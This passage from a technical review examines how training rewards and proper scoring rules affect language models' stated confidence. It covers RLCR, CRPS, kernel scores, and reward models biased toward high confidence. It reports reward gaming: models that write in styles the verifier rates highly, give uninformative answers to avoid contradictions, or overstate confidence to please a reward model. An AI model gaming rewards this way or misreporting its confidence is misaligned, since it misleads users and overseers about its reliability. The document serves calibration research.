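Chen and colleagues tried three variants that separate some of these differences. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction still made answers less relevant and lowered the AlpacaEval score. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50% also made replies worse, although a reply with almost half its claims wrong could still pass. The third variant, the closest test of grading itself, used Binary RAR's verifier to rate replies from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. These results suggest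 that partial credit contributed to the problem, but that checking the reply as a whole also mattered.

The all-or-nothing reward also depends on the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues set the weight of this penalty to 0.001 in one comparison, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The detail in the better answers therefore came from the original model, and the reward mainly removed errors. With a weak penalty, all-or-nothing grading can make answers as uninformative as partial credit does.

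### A confidence for each criterion

A trainer can ask the model for the probability that its reply meets each criterion and compare that with the judge's verdict, instead of giving points for expressions of doubt. Each verdict is yes or no, so applying RLCR to each criterion avoids the half-mark bonus from the previous section, and the model still earns the most for any given reply by reporting its confidence honestly.

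The model can still choose the wrong reply. Suppose two criteria carry equal weight and a length limit forces the model to choose between two replies. The first concentrates on one criterion and is certain to meet it and miss the other. The second covers both briefly and has a 60% chance of meeting each. The second has the higher expected score, 0.60 against 0.50.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average RLCR reward for each criterion is the square of the probability that the reply meets it. The first reply earns (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.50 and the second (0.6² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.36, so the reward favours the first, which is the worse reply. The first reply benefits because the model can predict perfectly that it will fail the second criterion. This distortion appears only when improving one part of a reply makes another part worse. Otherwise, the model would still do better to attempt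 the second criterion, because the reward rises with each probability.

The table compares this reward with some alternatives. The second and third rewards use a single confidence for the total score, and the second assumes the two 60% chances are independent.

| Reward | One criterion for certain | 60% chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR on each criterion | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| RLCR on the total score, with the half-mark bonus | 0.50 | 0.48 |
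| Repaired reward on the total score (2qs − q²) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| RLCR on each criterion, with the Brier penalty at weight 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The repaired reward favours the better reply, but it gives the user only one confidence number for the whole reply. Reducing the weight of the Brier penalty instead keeps a number for each criterion and limits the damage, as it did with a graded score.

No single reward can remove the distortion completely while strictly favouring honest confidence on every criterion. Suppose reply A is certain to meet only the first criterion, reply B is certain to meet only the second, and reply C will meet exactly one of them, with equal chances. The honest confidences for C are 50% and 50%, so its expected reward is the average of what those numbers would earn with A's outcome and with B's. Under a strictly proper rule, A and B each earn more than that by stating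 their own honest confidences, which are 100% and 0% for A and 0% and 100% for B. At least one of them therefore earns more than C, although all three replies have the same expected score of 0.5. To avoid this, the trainer has to reward the answer and the confidence separately ("How the training algorithm can override the reward, and how separate signals help").

A model normally doesn't see the rubric, but it needs to know the criteria before it can state a confidence for each. A trainer who wants to preserve the original task should show the criteria only after the model has finished its answer, because a model that sees them while writing can simply follow the list. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical criteria in the prompt, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75. At every stage of training with the weak judge, replies written with the criteria scored at least 0.45 higher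 than replies written without them.

The resulting numbers are also only as meaningful as the judge's verdicts. Suppose a criterion has two parts, the reply meets only one, and the judge gives credit in 70% of such cases. The model then gets the highest expected reward by reporting 70% confidence, even if it has enough information to determine that the reply fails the criterion. A calibration test that used the same judge would show no error.

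## Scoring a whole distribution so that near misses count honestly

A separate confidence for each criterion tells the user more than a single confidence for the whole reply. When a question has many possible answers, a trainer can go further and ask the model for a probability distribution, with a probability for each answer. The grader can then give credit for near misses and still make honest reporting the model's best strategy, which is often not the case when near-miss credit is given for a single number.

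### Ordered outcomes

Suppose an outcome can be low, medium or high, and it turns out to be high. One forecast gives these outcomes probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The Brier score for several outcomes adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so both forecasts score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The first forecast was closer, because it put the other 0.5 on medium instead of low, but the Brier score doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes.

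The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, takes the order into account by turning the forecast into answers to yes-or-no questions. Here the questions are whether the outcome is low and whether it is medium or lower. The correct answer to both is no. The first forecast gives "yes" probabilities of 0 and 0.5, so its loss is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25. The second gives 0.5 and 0.5, so its loss is 0.5. In general, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* defines it, the loss is

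RPS = sum over k of (Qₖ − Yₖ)²,

where Qₖ is the stated probability that the outcome is at or below level k, and Yₖ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Probability placed near the outcome is on the wrong side of fewer thresholds, so it costs less.

The score stays proper because each term is a Brier score for one threshold. Reporting the true distribution gives the true probability at every threshold, which minimizes each term's expected loss at the same time.

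This also closes the loophole of giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The model can't make the prediction easier, because the outcome it predicts doesn't depend on what it writes.

### Numbers

For numerical answers, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier losses over every possible threshold. An equivalent formula shows how it treats distance. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the reported distribution and y is the true value, the loss is

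CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the report and the truth, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the report. The table shows the expected loss, in patients, for several reports in the side-effect example, with the honest distribution in the first row.

| Report | Expected CRPS loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (40%), 6 (25%), 10 (35%) | 2.35 |
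| 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 2.50 |
| 6 for certain | 3.80 |
| 5 for certain | 4.00 |
| 0 for certain | 5.00 |

Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS of a single certain value is its absolute error. "Six" is therefore still the best report for a model that can state only one number, but it scores clearly worse than the honest distribution.

Without the second term, the honest distribution would no longer score best. It would lose 4.70 on average, while a report with all the probability on "six" would lose only 3.80. Squared distance has the same problem. The average squared distance between report and truth is 38 for the honest distribution and 19 for a report with all the probability on "five", the mean. Gneiting and Raftery warn about this score and an equivalent statistical criterion because both encourage a forecaster to report the mean as if it were certain.

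### Other distances, including distances between texts

The same construction works for many other measures of distance. If d(x, y) is the distance between two answers, the loss is E d(X, y) − ½ E d(X, X′). Statisticians call this a kernel score. They call it an energy score when d is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, raised to a power between 0 and 2. If d is 1 for different answers and 0 for identical ones, the loss is half the Brier score.

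However, the distance must be chosen so that, for any two distributions, the average distance between a draw from one and a draw from the other is at least the mean of the average distances within each. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the score is proper for distances that meet a slightly more technical version of this condition.

A tolerance band doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the distance is 0 for numbers within 2 of each other and 1 otherwise. In the side-effect example, the honest distribution has an expected loss of about 0.33, while reporting 40% for zero and 60% for eight has an expected loss of 0.24. Eight is within 2 of both six and ten, so the model again scores better by reporting a number to which it actually gives no probability.

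This matters for text, where graders often check whether two answers mean roughly the same thing. A grader may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, which reproduces the problem with the tolerance band. A safer method is to convert each text into a list of numbers with an embedding model and use the straight-line distance between the lists. That distance meets the condition, but it captures only the similarity that the embedding model measures. If "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have similar embeddings, the score only slightly penalizes a forecast that confuses them.

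### Should nearness count at all?

All sides in this dispute accept proper scoring rules, but they disagree about how to rank forecasts that are all somewhat wrong, as a model's forecasts usually are.

*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023), which deals with graded medical images, calls sensitivity to distance essential for ordered categories. In an example from *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), two forecasts of a wind farm's output both give 60% to the range that occurs. One puts the remaining 40% on the neighbouring ranges, and the other puts it on the farthest ones. Both forecasts get the same quadratic score, but the first gets a better ranked score.

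Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. Apart from rescaling, the log score is the only proper rule for numerical outcomes that depends on nothing else in the forecast. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that another rule, CRPS, gives a forecast its best score when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that value zero probability density.

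Suppose five patients had a side effect. One forecast gives 50% each to four and six. Another gives 40% to five and 30% each to two and eight. The first loses 0.50 under CRPS and the second 0.54, although only the second gave the true number any probability. The log score would give the first forecast an infinite penalty. Du also notes that a smooth change of scale, such as taking logarithms of the outcome, can change which forecast scores better under CRPS but never changes the ranking under the log score.

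Football forecasters have had the same argument. In 2012, Constantinou and Fenton recommended the ranked score because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. In one of their examples, the home team wins. The first forecast gives home win, draw and away win probabilities of 57, 33 and 10%, and the second gives them 60, 20 and 20%. The ranked score gives the first forecast a slightly lower loss (0.195 against 0.200), and Constantinou and Fenton agree that the first is better. The Brier and log scores rate the second better.

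Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that a single match result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. In two simulation experiments, the log score identified the perfect forecasts more quickly than the other two scores.

These experiments support using the log score to find the true probabilities, but they don't measure how much a miss matters to the user. A clinic that orders five tests for four or six patients is off by only one, so CRPS fits its needs well. Someone who needs the exact number has more reason to prefer the log score.

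### A training comparison with ordered outcomes

*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards with and without credit for nearness. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained to predict how much faster a program would run on a graphics processor than a reference program. The model gave probabilities for eight ranges of speed, from much slower to much faster. One reward gave a point if the range the model named as most likely was correct. A second reward added the Brier score, and a third instead added the ranked score, which the paper calls CRPS.

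In the table, ECE compares the probability the model assigned to its predicted range with how often that range was correct. "Best speed found" is the speed of the fastest program among the model's top-ranked candidates, as a share of the fastest available speed.

| Training reward | ECE | Best speed found | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.44 | 82.9% | – |
| Correctness only | 0.41 | 81.6% | −812 tokens |
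| Correctness and ranked score | 0.42 | 81.8% | +184 tokens |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.34 | 84.9% | −982 tokens |

Khan and colleagues expected training with the ranked score to rank programs better than training with the Brier score, but the Brier score did better. That difference could be noise, since the base model's result had a standard deviation of almost 4 points across three repeats. The difference in ECE is much larger than the variation between repeats, although an ECE of 0.34 is still large.

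The scale of the two rewards may explain the difference. The ranked score divides the loss by seven, the number of thresholds. A forecast that puts all its probability on the range next to the true one therefore loses only 1/7 of a point, compared with a full point under the Brier score. For near misses, the ranked score adds little to the correctness reward, and the model trained with it ended up close to the one trained on correctness alone. The ECE also counts only exact matches, which favours the Brier score. The result is therefore weak evidence against giving credit for near misses in general. A comparison with a heavier weight on the ranked score would be more informative.

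The point awarded for correctness doesn't give the model a reason to misreport its probabilities, as long as the predicted range is the one with the highest stated probability. Rewarding a forecast when its most likely outcome occurs is a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one, and the sum of two proper rules is proper.

### Scoring a group of sampled numbers

A model can also express a distribution through the variation in its replies to the same question, without writing any probabilities. Park and colleagues train this variation directly with their Distribution-Aware Reward. They sample 12 numbers for each question, treat them as a distribution and compute its CRPS. Each number's reward is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without it.

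In one of their examples, the true value is 5 and the replies are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error gives these replies rewards of −4, −1 and −9. The average is about −4.7, so GRPO would make 3 and 4 more likely and 8 less likely. Under the group reward, 4 and 8 each earn about 0.36 and 3 earns 0.11, so GRPO would instead make 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely. The 8 is farthest from the true value, but it is the only reply above it, whereas 3 adds little to a group that already contains 4.

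Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on five tasks, predicting the speed or memory use of programs and three properties of molecules. They then checked how often the true value fell inside intervals meant to contain it 90% of the time. Across the tasks, the gap from 90% averaged 42 percentage points after training with squared error, 15 after supervised fine-tuning and 3 with the group reward. They had rescaled the spread of every method's predictions before this test, so the reward alone doesn't explain the 3-point gap, but the other methods were still far off even after rescaling.

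The squared-error reward narrowed the spread, as the theory predicts. On the program-speed task, the standard deviation of the replies was 0.014 milliseconds after supervised fine-tuning, 0.001 with squared error and 0.005 with the group reward. The rank correlation between predicted and actual speeds was also higher with the group reward than with squared error, at 0.66 against 0.60. However, supervised fine-tuning had the best CRPS on this task, 0.307 against 0.339 for the group reward. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult programs for which the group reward's narrower predictions were badly wrong. The group reward has the better CRPS when the worst 2% of cases are excluded.

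Part of that narrowness may come from the formula, which includes each reply's zero distance from itself when it averages the distances between replies. With 12 replies, the model gets credit for only 11/12 of the true spread. Park and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe it as slight, but it matters more at the extremes. A short derivation shows that if the true value has probability P of falling below some threshold, the best share of replies below it is ½ + (12/11)(P − ½) instead of P. The best share is then only about 1% for a tail with a 5% chance, and zero for a tail with less than about a 4% chance. An interval that holds 90% of the replies would contain the truth only 82.5% of the time.

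*Swift* (2025), a weather forecasting model, fixes this by using a "fair" version of CRPS that doesn't compare each sample with itself. For 12 replies, this multiplies the spread term by 12/11, and the honest distribution again scores best.

### Several answers with probabilities

Sampling works poorly for users who ask only once, but the model can instead write several answers with a probability for each. Puri and colleagues' method, described earlier, does this for diagnoses, factual questions and short programs.

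Its effect on calibration varied by task. For the first diagnosis in the list, Puri and colleagues report an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence. On HotpotQA questions with missing information, the ECE of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The three probabilities tended to add up to 1, even though the list contained the right answer only 27% of the time. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model had before training, which reinforcement learning did not correct. The reward isn't the cause, because it requires only that the total not exceed 1 and gives a higher score for honest probabilities.

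This method scores each candidate as either right or wrong, so it gives no credit for near misses. A trainer could add that credit by applying a kernel score to the list. The model would then have to assign the remaining probability to "none of these", and the trainer would have to decide how far "none of these" is from the truth.

### Scoring rules for text

Many replies consist of several statements instead of a number or a choice. Wu and Hartline's ElicitationGPT (2024), which Lu and colleagues build on, scores such texts by reducing them to yes-or-no points. They developed it for students who review each other's homework. A language model extracts points such as "the base case is correct" from the instructor's reviews of an assignment. For each point, it then determines whether the instructor and the student each agree, disagree or don't mention it. A proper scoring rule scores each point,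 and the review's total score is the average. A review that gets four of five points right therefore earns partial credit.

If a student doesn't mention a point, the method treats this as a report of the point's usual frequency. Suppose instructors find that 20% of submissions have a faulty base case. Under one of the rules, not mentioning the base case earns 0.5. Calling it faulty earns 1 if it is faulty and 0.375 if it is correct, while calling it correct earns 0.625 if it is correct and 0 if it is faulty. A student who hasn't read the homework expects 0.5 from all three options, so inventing a criticism gains nothing on average. A student who is 60% sure the base case is faulty expects 0.75 from saying so.

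Adding up the scores for separate points doesn't create the distortion that affected rubrics with a confidence for each criterion, because the points are facts about someone else's homework and the reviewer can't change them.

For this guarantee, Lu and colleagues assume that the language model reads the instructor's reviews perfectly. It may misread the student's reviews, as long as it gets each point wrong no more than half the time. It may also extract the wrong points, which makes the score less useful but doesn't weaken the incentive to report honestly. However often it misreads the student's reviews, a student who knows nothing can't expect to score higher than by saying "I don't know".

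These conditions give reviewers a reason to report the direction of an opinion honestly, but not its strength. Lu and colleagues allow only three readings of each point because the student reviews in their data either took a definite position on a point or didn't mention it. "Probably faulty" and "certainly faulty" can therefore earn the same score. And if the judge reads blunt statements correctly more often than hedged ones, blunt wording scores higher on average at any level of confidence above 20%. To use this method on a language model, a trainer would need a judge that can convert phrases into probabilities, and would have to check that the judge's readings don't depend on style.

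A proper score also isn't necessarily useful. The simple average of these proper scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with instructors' marks for the students' reviews. Lu and colleagues raised this to 0.72 by choosing the proper rule closest to the instructors' marks. They did not train a model on the resulting scores.

### More output and no single answer

Giving several answers with probabilities sometimes adds little output. In the diagnosis task, Puri and colleagues' model used an average of 510 tokens to give three diagnoses with probabilities, while the single-answer model used about 460 for one reply and 1,378 for three. The group reward takes more compute at the time of use, because Park and colleagues draw 32 replies for each prediction.

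A model can report a distribution over a number very briefly by naming a standard curve and its parameters. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for curves like this for 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes, but did not train them on CRPS. OpenAI's o4-mini had about the same CRPS loss on company finance as an estimate from five data points, but 2.4 times the loss of such an estimate on salaries. A standard curve can't represent every belief. In the side-effect example, a bell curve would put much of its probability on numbers the model considers impossible.

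When a user wants one answer, a model trained to vary its replies in proportion to their probabilities would answer "none", "six" or "ten" at random. Its reply would on average be further from the truth than if it always answered "six". Reporting the whole distribution avoids this randomness, but the user still has to choose the number that suits their purpose. A program can make this choice after the model reports its distribution. If the reward scores only the distribution, the choice doesn't affect which report gets the highest reward.

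## What reinforcement learning has done to calibration in practice

Most published measurements of calibration come from models whose training included no proper scoring rule for confidence. They cover two quantities, the confidence a model states in an answer and the probability that it gives that answer. Training can change one without changing the other. Researchers read answer probabilities from the model's word probabilities or estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model replies "1867" in nine of ten attempts and writes "70%" each time, its stated confidence is 70%, but its answer probability is about 90%.

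### Answer probabilities before and after post-training

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows calibration curves for GPT-4 on some of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, before and after post-training, which included RLHF. Before post-training, the model's probabilities for options A to D generally matched how often those options were right. Post-training made the match significantly worse. The curves don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other post-training steps, and they don't measure stated confidence.

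A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had reported the same outcome from a quick experiment. An RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales them to sum to 1, so with two options, 95% and 5% become about 76% and 24%. Since one setting worked for several tasks, RLHF had probably made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

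Right-or-wrong grading rewards this kind of exaggeration. As the section on near misses showed, a model earns more by always giving the most likely answer than by varying its reply. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right given what the model knows, the model does best to give it every time. Such grading therefore favours overconfident answer probabilities even when it ignores stated confidence. Puri and colleagues likewise note that training for the highest average reward can put much of a model's probability on a single output.

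Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, has a different effect because its loss is the log score, a proper scoring rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the initial model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

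The damage is often reversible. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195. Adjusting the temperature lowered it to 0.113, and further fine-tuning for calibration lowered it to 0.024. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 by using a smaller model that had not been post-trained as a reference.

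The size of the error also differs widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Asking RLHF models for their confidence

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five RLHF models to state their confidence, without training them to do so. For comparison, they also sampled ten replies to each question and took the share giving the most common answer as that answer's probability. The table shows ECE averaged over three question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the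 guess with the highest probability.

| Model | Answer probability | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

When the models gave one guess, their stated confidence was only slightly better calibrated than their answer probabilities, and for Claude 1 it was slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from asking for alternative answers. The results show that a model with poorly calibrated answer probabilities can still state fairly well-calibrated confidence. They don't show whether RLHF improved or worsened the calibration of stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues did not ask the same models for a stated confidence before RLHF.

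### Reward models that prefer high confidence

RLHF can directly change the confidence a model states if the reward model's input includes it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with almost 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response. To every response they added a line stating a random confidence, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3).

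In one test, each reward model compared two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, so only the score could affect its preference. In another, the worse response had the high score and the better response had the low one. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model had the preference described. The last row shows results for a reward model that Leng and colleagues retrained to remove the bias.

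| Reward model | Better response over worse, no confidence shown | High over low confidence, same better response | High over low confidence, same worse response | Worse response with high confidence over better with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama 3 reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Llama 3, retrained | 82% | 64% | 38% | 31% |

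ArmoRM scored 87% of the worse responses higher when they expressed high confidence than when they expressed low confidence. A reward model that matched confidence to quality would have done the opposite. Confidence also usually outweighed quality, as ArmoRM scored most worse responses with high confidence above better ones with low confidence. This is the extra reward for sounding sure described in the section on scoring rules, without a Brier term to limit it.

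The preference is less simple for words than for numbers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), OpenAssistant's reward model gave an average score of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to statements with phrases expressing certainty, and −1.9 to statements with phrases expressing doubt.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections to training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. The other, PPO-C, keeps the reward model but removes the confidence line before scoring. If r is the response's score, r̄ is a running average of such scores and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

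r + 2(r − r̄)(q − 0.5).

PPO-C removes the bonus for high confidence, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in q, so the best report is 100% if the response's expected score is above average and 0% if it is below, much as with plain distance. When q is 0, the reward is r̄ whatever the response. On questions where even the best response has a below-average expected score, a careless reply with 0% confidence therefore gets the same reward as a careful one. PPO-M is similarly limited because its training pairs reward the right direction of confidence but not a particular value.

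### When the reward pays for confidence

Leng and colleagues' training runs help separate the effects of a reward that favors high confidence from those of one that ignores it. In ordinary PPO, none of the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. In another run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the original reward model scored the responses with the stated confidence included. The table shows averages over six question sets for Llama 3 8B when it reasons before answering. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

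| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58% | 0.35 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 64% | 0.30 | 94% |
| PPO with confidence visible to the reward model | 64% | 0.35 | 99% |
| PPO-M | 66% | 0.26 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 66% | 0.21 | 87% |

Including the confidence in the original reward model's input raised average confidence from about 94% to 99% and made it less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.58 to 0.54. On Mistral-7B, the same change barely affected average confidence, perhaps because it was already about 96% before PPO. The corrections lowered ECE on both models, even though the theory gives no reason to expect them to produce good intermediate values.

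Leng and colleagues' results are mixed on whether ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than SFT alone, although they write that it does. Across two models, six sets of questions and two ways of prompting, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. They found a clearer shift in publicly released models, which stated high confidence on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, more often after training with PPO or DPO than before it. The evidence is therefore stronger for a bias in reward models than for the claim that RLHF always increases overconfidence.

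### When the reward ignores confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on correctness, not on stated confidence, yet the model stated 90 to 100% confidence for almost every HotpotQA answer. One possible explanation comes from the simplified training model in the background section, in which the push on an output equals its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

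Suppose half of a model's responses to a question state 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half state 60% and are right 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so the push toward stating 90% is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.05, and the push toward stating 60% is −0.05. Training makes 90% more common because it tends to accompany right answers, even though the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Once answers are equally likely to be right at either confidence level, this push disappears, but nothing moves the confidence back down. Overconfidence in the starting model would persist for the same reason.

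The two causes call for different remedies. If the reward does not depend on stated confidence, adding a Brier term with any positive weight gives the honest report the highest expected reward. If the reward includes a bonus for high confidence, the report that maximizes expected reward is still overconfident after the Brier term is added (see the section on scoring rules). A trainer then has to remove the bonus, for example by hiding the stated confidence from the reward model, or make the Brier term much larger.

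Even with a good reward, training needs varied confidence statements to select from. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidences cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even under RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this clustering persists throughout training with calibration rewards. In that paper, supervised training on better confidence statements before reinforcement learning improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without lowering accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model often states different confidences when it gives the same answer several times.

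Training can still change stated confidence substantially. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a calibration reward made a model report low confidence on most of its wrong answers without reducing its accuracy. The paper's analysis suggests that the model already had information about which answers were doubtful, and that training mainly taught it to express this. But the training algorithm can also make calibration worse. In a synthetic test, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found an ECE of 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 when GRPO's division by the spread of rewards was removed (see "How the training algorithm can override the reward, and how separate signals help").

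### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLVR

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared SFT with RLVR. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or a content moderation task, where the model decides whether a prompt is safe. For RLVR they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. They measured the probability of the word or letter that gives the final decision, so their results concern answer probabilities.

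The table averages the three models. Its last row is a correction that Yaldiz and colleagues propose.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | Moderation accuracy | Moderation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.23 | 79.4% | 0.19 |
| SFT | 76.3% | 0.07 | 86.5% | 0.04 |
| GRPO | 79.8% | 0.19 | 88.5% | 0.11 |
| GRPO with correction | 78.4% | 0.13 | 88.9% | 0.08 |

GRPO lowered ECE, but only because accuracy rose. The models were overconfident before and after training. Their average confidence on CommonsenseQA, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, was about 97.5% before training and 98.5% after it.

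To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. For each model and task, the final decision had a probability above 99% in more than 94% of responses. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different decision, the model switched to that decision in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final word seems to repeat a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. A model whose reasoning leads to A in seven of ten attempts may still give its final word a probability of 99% every time, so only repeated sampling would reveal its uncertainty.

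Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR can't improve calibration because the model produces no calibrated responses to reinforce. The lack of such responses would be an obstacle for a reward that scored the final word's probability. But a right-or-wrong reward gives every right answer the same credit, so it wouldn't favour calibrated responses even if the model produced them.

The GRPO models also reason before deciding, while the SFT models decide immediately, so the comparison changes more than the training method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* warns that reasoning before answering can itself break calibration, so the reasoning may explain some of the difference.

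The proposed correction applies GRPO to the reasoning and a separate loss to the final decision. This loss pushes the decision's probability towards 100% if it is right and towards an equal split among the options if it is wrong. With K options and a probability p of being right, the average target is p + (1 − p)/K. A moderation decision has two options, so one with a 70% chance of being right has an average target of 85%. The models are 89% accurate, so their targets would be 5 to 6 percentage points too high on average, which could explain most of the remaining error on moderation. Pushing wrong decisions towards the correct option instead would make the average target equal p, but Yaldiz and colleagues avoid targets that could make the final decision contradict the reasoning.

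### What results for leading models can show

Public results for the leading models of 2026 give more information about abstention than about stated confidence. AA-Omniscience, a factual test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of refusing or admitting ignorance. The o4-mini results from the section on abstention would give a rate of 97%, since the model answered 76.8% of questions wrongly out of the 79.4% it didn't get right. The GPT-5-mini results would give 25%. According to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

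Knowing more facts doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

Stated confidence can still be far off in recent models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had models label texts for qualities such as humour. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.33 on humour and 0.62 on how dominant or in control a text sounds. A standard rescaling fitted to 1,000 labelled examples reduced these errors to 0.03 and below 0.01. But the Brier loss on humour was still 0.235 after rescaling, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. Rescaling had corrected the average level of confidence, but the scores were still of little use for telling which labels were right.

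None of these results can show which reward a model was trained on. As the section on abstention showed, different combinations of abstention credit, error penalties and near-miss credit can produce the same threshold for answering, so models trained on different rewards could abstain on the same questions. Supervised examples or instructions could also produce this behaviour. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives, but many rewards could correspond to the same objective.

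### The missing test of partial credit

No published experiment appears to vary only the amount of partial credit and measure the effect on stated confidence. The closest comparisons each leave out part of the question or change something else:

- Whitehouse and colleagues added and removed half credit for near misses, but their model didn't state a confidence.
- The LoVeC experiments measured stated confidence on graded answers, but changed the formula that scored the confidence and kept the grades the same.
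- Chen and colleagues compared graded with all-or-nothing factuality rewards, but the two also checked claims differently.
- Khan and colleagues changed whether the score for a probability forecast gave credit for nearness. The scale of the score changed as well, and the model's most likely answer still earned credit only if it was exactly right.

Leng and colleagues' reward models give graded scores, but those scores depend on style and, in some runs, stated confidence, as well as correctness. Yaldiz and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards.

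A direct test could use two-part questions like the one about the Suez Canal and train copies of one model with a credit of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 for half-right answers. For an answer with a 30% chance of being fully right that is otherwise half right, the theory's predictions depend on how the reward treats confidence. If the reward penalizes the squared difference between confidence and full correctness, the best report is 30% at every level of partial credit. If it penalizes the squared difference between confidence and the graded score, the best report rises from 30% to 47.5% and then 65% as the credit increases. If the reward ignores confidence, every report earns the same reward, so any change in reported confidence must come from the training process.

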